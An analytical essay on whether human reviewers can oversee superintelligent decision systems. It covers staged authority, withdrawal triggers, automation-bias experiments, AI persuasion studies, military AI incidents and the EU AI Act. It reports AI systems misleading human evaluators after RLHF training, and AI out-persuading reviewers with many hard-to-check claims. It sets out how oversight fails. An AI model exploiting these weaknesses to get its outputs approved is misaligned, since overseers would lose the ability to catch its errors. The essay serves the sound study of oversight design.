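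**The company could widen the system's authority only as good results accumulate.** It could start with advice, then allow cuts of 200 MW, and later raise the limit. Decisions would be slower, and perhaps worse, for years. The company would also have to count results separately for each kind of emergency. With 12 emergencies a year, one of them in deep cold, ten years without a failure would show that the overall failure rate is probably below 2.5%, but that the rate in deep cold is probably only below 26%. Small cuts might never expose the flaw. If the power stations have enough gas in reserve to keep running through a 200 MW cut in the north, the flaw won't show up until the company allows cuts of 1,000 MW.

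To keep their skills, staff could handle one minor emergency in ten without the system. If their decisions cause 20% more harm than the system's would in those cases, average harm across minor emergencies rises by 2%. Practice on minor emergencies won't prepare staff for a gas shortage, and they may make the same assumption as the system. Practice also can't preserve skills that people never had, which limits this approach for a superintelligence.

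**A rehearsed way to withdraw.** Suppose switching to manual control takes 40 minutes the first time and ten minutes after practice, so that only practiced staff can do it within the 15 minutes. Each rehearsal takes staff time and carries some risk of an accidental power cut. Staff also need to know when to withdraw, so the company should set a trigger in advance. For example, staff could take control if supply falls by more than 300 MW within 90 minutes of a cut. This would catch the gas problem after an hour, because the trigger depends only on the fall in supply, whatever the cause. It would miss harm that doesn't affect supply, such as deaths in unheated homes.

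With the cap and the trigger in place, staff take over after an hour, when 1,000 MW is disconnected and there is a new shortage of 800 MW. If they make the new cuts in the south, the total disconnected reaches 1,800 MW and stops growing. They can then disconnect other districts to free up power, reconnect the pumps, and supply will begin to recover. But if they follow the system's advice and cut more of the north, the losses will continue as they would have without the safeguards.

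## Whether human reviewers would catch the errors

Nearly every safeguard for the dams and the grid relies on a person noticing that something is wrong. That person needs enough time to examine the decision, evidence that didn't come from the system, the competence to interpret it, and the authority to refuse. A reviewer who lacks any of these will fail, so the chances multiply:

chance of catching an error = T × E × C × A,

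where T is the chance of having enough time, E the chance of also having independent evidence, C the chance of then understanding it, and A the chance of then being able to act on it. If each is 90%, the reviewer catches 66% of errors. If one drops to 10% while the others stay at 90%, the reviewer catches 7%.

Nobody can test reviewers against a superintelligence yet, so the evidence comes from experiments with weaker systems and from military incidents.

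### How better systems weaken their reviewers

If a system makes ten times as many decisions, the same staff have a tenth of the time to review each one. An institution could hire ten times as many reviewers, but institutions often buy these systems to save staff time.

Independent evidence tends to disappear because it looks redundant. Once the dam system forecasts better than any hydrologist, paying for a second forecast is hard to justify. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) asks what "in the loop" means in the extreme case where everything a president knows comes from screens driven by a language model.

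Greater capability also makes the reasoning harder to judge. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Proof-checking software, for example, can verify a proof that no human could have discovered, but there is no such software for an estimate of how often two great storms will come in one week. Without a reliable check, people judge an answer by how convincing it looks. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers. Training the model on human approval didn't make its answers more accurate, but it increased how often people accepted wrong ones by 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming tasks.

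Reviewers usually keep the formal authority to overrule the system, but that authority can be hard to use. An engineer at the dams could always have ordered lower water levels. Few people could keep giving that order for long, because it would have meant giving up extra stored water worth $100 million a year, and in 199 years out of 200 there would have been no flood to show that the engineer was right.

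### When to overrule a more accurate system

Whether to act on a reviewer's objection depends on how accurate both the system and the reviewer are. In the table below, the reviewer objects to 90% of the system's errors and 5% of its correct decisions. The last column shows how many times worse the caught errors must be, on average, than wrongly overruling a correct decision to make acting on the objections worthwhile.

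| System's error rate | Objections per 100,000 decisions | Share of objections that are right | Harm ratio at which overruling pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,850 | 15% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 5,085 | 1.8% | 56 |
| 0.01% | 5,009 | 0.2% | 556 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but as the system improves, almost every objection turns out to be wrong, and managers have good reason to stop listening. A reviewer who responds by objecting less adds little, while one who keeps overruling the system makes the typical decision worse. At the dams, overruling could still be worthwhile. If a twin storm costs $60 billion and a year of lower water costs $100 million, the storm costs 600 times as much, so overruling would be worthwhile even in the last row.

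The dilemma is less severe if an objection leads to an investigation instead of a veto. Investigating 5,009 objections to find nine errors is worthwhile if one of those errors could flood thirty valleys and it is safe to wait, but it is impossible when a power grid will shut down in 15 minutes.

Even the 90% catch rate in the table is probably too high, because people are worse at finding things that are rare. In a 2005 experiment modeled on baggage screening, Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports keep screeners alert by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images, and an institution could plant errors among a system's proposals in the same way. But people would have to invent those errors, and those who had never considered twin storms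 would not have planted an error involving twin storms.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experimenters can measure automation bias by making the machine wrong on purpose. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists ratings of mammograms that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The suggestions were wrong on 12 of the 40 test images, so the radiologists' mistakes can't be explained by the AI's errors being rare.

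Training doesn't stop people from being misled by an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a study of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but for half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The study was small, but its participants knew more about the weaknesses of language models than most reviewers do.

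People also miss problems that a machine doesn't flag. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that reviewers can take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, even when the system couldn't detect the problem or had incomplete training data. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a similar effect in 1999 among students monitoring a simulated cockpit. Students with a computerized aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it was set to miss, compared with 97% for students without the aid. The dam system gave no warning about twin storms for eleven years, so the engineers had no alarm to investigate.

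Reviewers who start out suspicious of a system can come to approve its outputs out of habit. GZERO Media (2026) relays the journalist Katrina Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was skeptical of an AI system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had flagged each target. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how a system's good record can make a reviewer less attentive.

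Stein argues that people who routinely see AI output before forming their own judgment gradually come to review differently, in ways they find hard to notice. The obvious remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the system's answer. This takes about as long as doing the work without the system, so institutions would probably do it only for a sample of decisions. The sample would reveal common disagreements but could easily miss a rare one.

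### Whether people and AI do better together

Reviewers can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed difficult cases, some with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access could have scored higher by accepting its answers.

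Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that such results were typical across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = −0.23). The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Teams lost most on tasks that involved making a decision and did better on those that involved creating something.

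The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but newer ones are more often the stronger partner. A superintelligence always would be, so the meta-analysis is fairly strong evidence that human reviewers would reduce average accuracy. It is much weaker evidence that review isn't worth having, because most of the experiments measured ordinary performance, whereas reviewers of high-stakes decisions are there to prevent irreversible errors. A human-AI team could do worse than the AI alone on most decisions and still be the better choice if it avoided one such error.

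### Arguing with a better persuader

In most of these experiments, the machine displayed an answer or some advice. A more capable system could also argue with a reviewer who disagreed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In the first, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

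The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After two half-day coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, returning debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional canvassers who had worked as fundraisers for the charity's former contractor.

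The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. People could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which is the most worrying finding for reviewers. They were almost no more likely to think their partner had made things up when a higher share of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

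Suppose the dam system answers an engineer's objection with 37 claims about rainfall, turbines and past floods. All are true except the claim that great storms occur independently of one another. The system would believe all 37, so there would be no deception to detect. An engineer who checked half of the claims at random would have about a 50% chance of missing the false one.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested members of the public, most of whom had no special expertise or responsibility for a decision. Expert reviewers might be harder to persuade, though greater knowledge of the issue reduced the AI's advantage over human persuaders only from 7.0 to 5.4 points. The AI's effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the team contacted again five to ten months later. This is little help to a reviewer who signs right after the conversation, but it is a reason to delay approvals that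 can wait.

The results suggest making the system argue briefly and slowly, which is easy to do. Giving the reviewer an AI advocate for each side might work better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two copies of a model defended opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges hadn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the questions and possible answers. The debaters could quote the story, which gave the judges some evidence. But two copies of the dam system arguing over the water level would both assume that storms are independent, so the engineer might never hear that assumption challenged.

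### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship that spring, during the war with Iran. Their story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's request for comment.

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a Special Operations Command analyst entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo was linked to a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, a format officers are used to treating as reliable, and the report circulated through the military.

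Four sources said the military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, according to two sources in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* and all four in Ynetnews' account. Aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after they examined the report more closely and discovered that an AI chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what China would have done.

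CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) notes that the public also doesn't know how officials found the error. Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias, but work pressure could also explain it. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that some intelligence officials said rapid adoption of AI was pushing analysts to produce and share information faster.

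The reformatting probably did as much damage as the original mistake, because it hid where the claim came from. If five officers can see the raw evidence behind a report, and each has an independent 40% chance of spotting an error in it, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If they see only a polished report, they could all miss the error for the same reason, and a sixth officer could mistake their lack of objections for five separate checks. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

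Human review worked in this case, but only just. Reviewers would have had a better chance of catching errors if every report had to identify AI-generated claims and show the evidence for them. Hindustan Times reports that the US government has no single standard for checking AI output.

### Minab and Lavender

Other military disasters involving AI had different causes, and better machine reasoning would not have prevented all of them. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that it killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. According to preliminary findings reported by Military Times, US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that didn't show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*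 reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

This looks more like a failure of data and checking than of reasoning. The United States hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes per target. Shanahan, whose warning about AI's influence on commanders concerned this kind of work, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The reviewers' competence had therefore declined before the software arrived, but the software contributed by making the pace of the strikes possible.

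The Israeli military reportedly used a system called Lavender to identify members of Hamas in Gaza. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Lavender was wrong as much as 10% of the time and that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp". One of the magazine's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check can't reveal that a man was wrongly classed as a fighter. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only help analysts. If the magazine's account is right, faulty classification and hasty review both contributed to the deaths.

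### The false alarms of 1960 and 1983

Supporters of human review often point to two nuclear false alarms that people recognized in time. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, retells both in the journal *Survival*, according to RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet. On October 5, 1960, a new radar in Greenland picked up the moon rising over Norway and warned the North American air defense command of a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty.

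The officers on duty knew that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a meeting of the United Nations. This was in the newspapers, but it was not part of the radar's calculation. A certainty of 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1 in favor of an attack. If the Soviet Union was 10,000 times less likely to attack while its leader was in a target city, the odds fall to about 1 to 10, and the chance of an attack to 9%.

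On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He treated the alarm as false because he distrusted the new system and thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Orlando believes Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a retaliation, though nobody can know that. Petrov later described his judgment as a 50-50 guess.

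These cases are weaker evidence for human judgment than they seem. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all without thinking would have a perfect record. The cases do show the value of evidence from outside the system.

That advantage would mostly disappear against a superintelligence. It would know where foreign leaders were and how many missiles a first strike requires, and it would have read about Petrov. Agahi describes proposals for AI to compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles and to recognize faulty sensors. He cautions, however, that judging whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that AI may lack. This is a good reason to distrust current systems, but a superintelligence would probably lack only what nobody had recorded, such as a private conversation between two generals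 or the families' memories of an earlier twin storm.

A person could still help by reasoning differently, since a system can have all the facts and misjudge how they fit together. But the warning system Petrov overruled couldn't argue with him. If he had told a superintelligence that five missiles were too few for a real attack, it could have replied that five were enough to kill the Soviet leadership and paralyze the response. A reviewer who always gave way to a better argument would have reported the false alarm as an attack.

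### Blind spots that people bring

Reviewers' own biases can also lead them to approve a bad decision. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans on when they would support a nuclear strike. Several psychological effects increased support, including psychic numbing, in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths increased.

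In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, Slovic and Lin illustrate psychic numbing with a remark by the scientist Albert Szent-Györgyi. He said he would risk his life for one suffering man, yet could talk impersonally about a hundred million dead, because he could not multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million. A computer can do that multiplication, so in principle AI could correct for the numbing.

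*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* points out that AI models learn from human material and often magnify human biases. If a system has learned to treat distant deaths as a statistic, its reviewers are unlikely to object, because its reasoning will feel natural to them. Even an unbiased system could lead reviewers to think this way through how it summarizes the deaths. For example, a report that lists expected American losses by name and unit but gives enemy civilian deaths as a single total would make a strike easier to approve, even if every statement in it were true.

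Slovic has come to doubt that reducing these risks is enough. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* summarizes his 2026 view that AI deceptions and the deceptions of our own minds may make nuclear war inevitable unless people eliminate the weapons. Even so, reducing the yearly risk could delay a war for a long time. If the risk is 1% a year, there is an even chance of a war within 69 years. If it is 0.1% a year, that period grows to 693 years.

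Before a crisis, officials could require every recommendation to give deaths on all sides in the same format and to state each outcome as both lives saved and lives lost. This wouldn't reveal a wrong estimate, but it would keep the system's wording from determining their decision.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal requirement for human review, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, with stronger measures for systems that carry greater risks or have more autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, at least two people must separately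 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law addresses the time they have for review much less directly, and apart from the biometric rule, it doesn't give them an independent source of evidence. Awareness of automation bias is also only a modest protection, since the doctors with 20 hours of training still followed bad advice.

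These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly beforehand. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and some safety functions in water supply, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products covered by EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A European dam authority might then have to comply, but the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so an intelligence chatbot like the one in the ship incident might not be covered.
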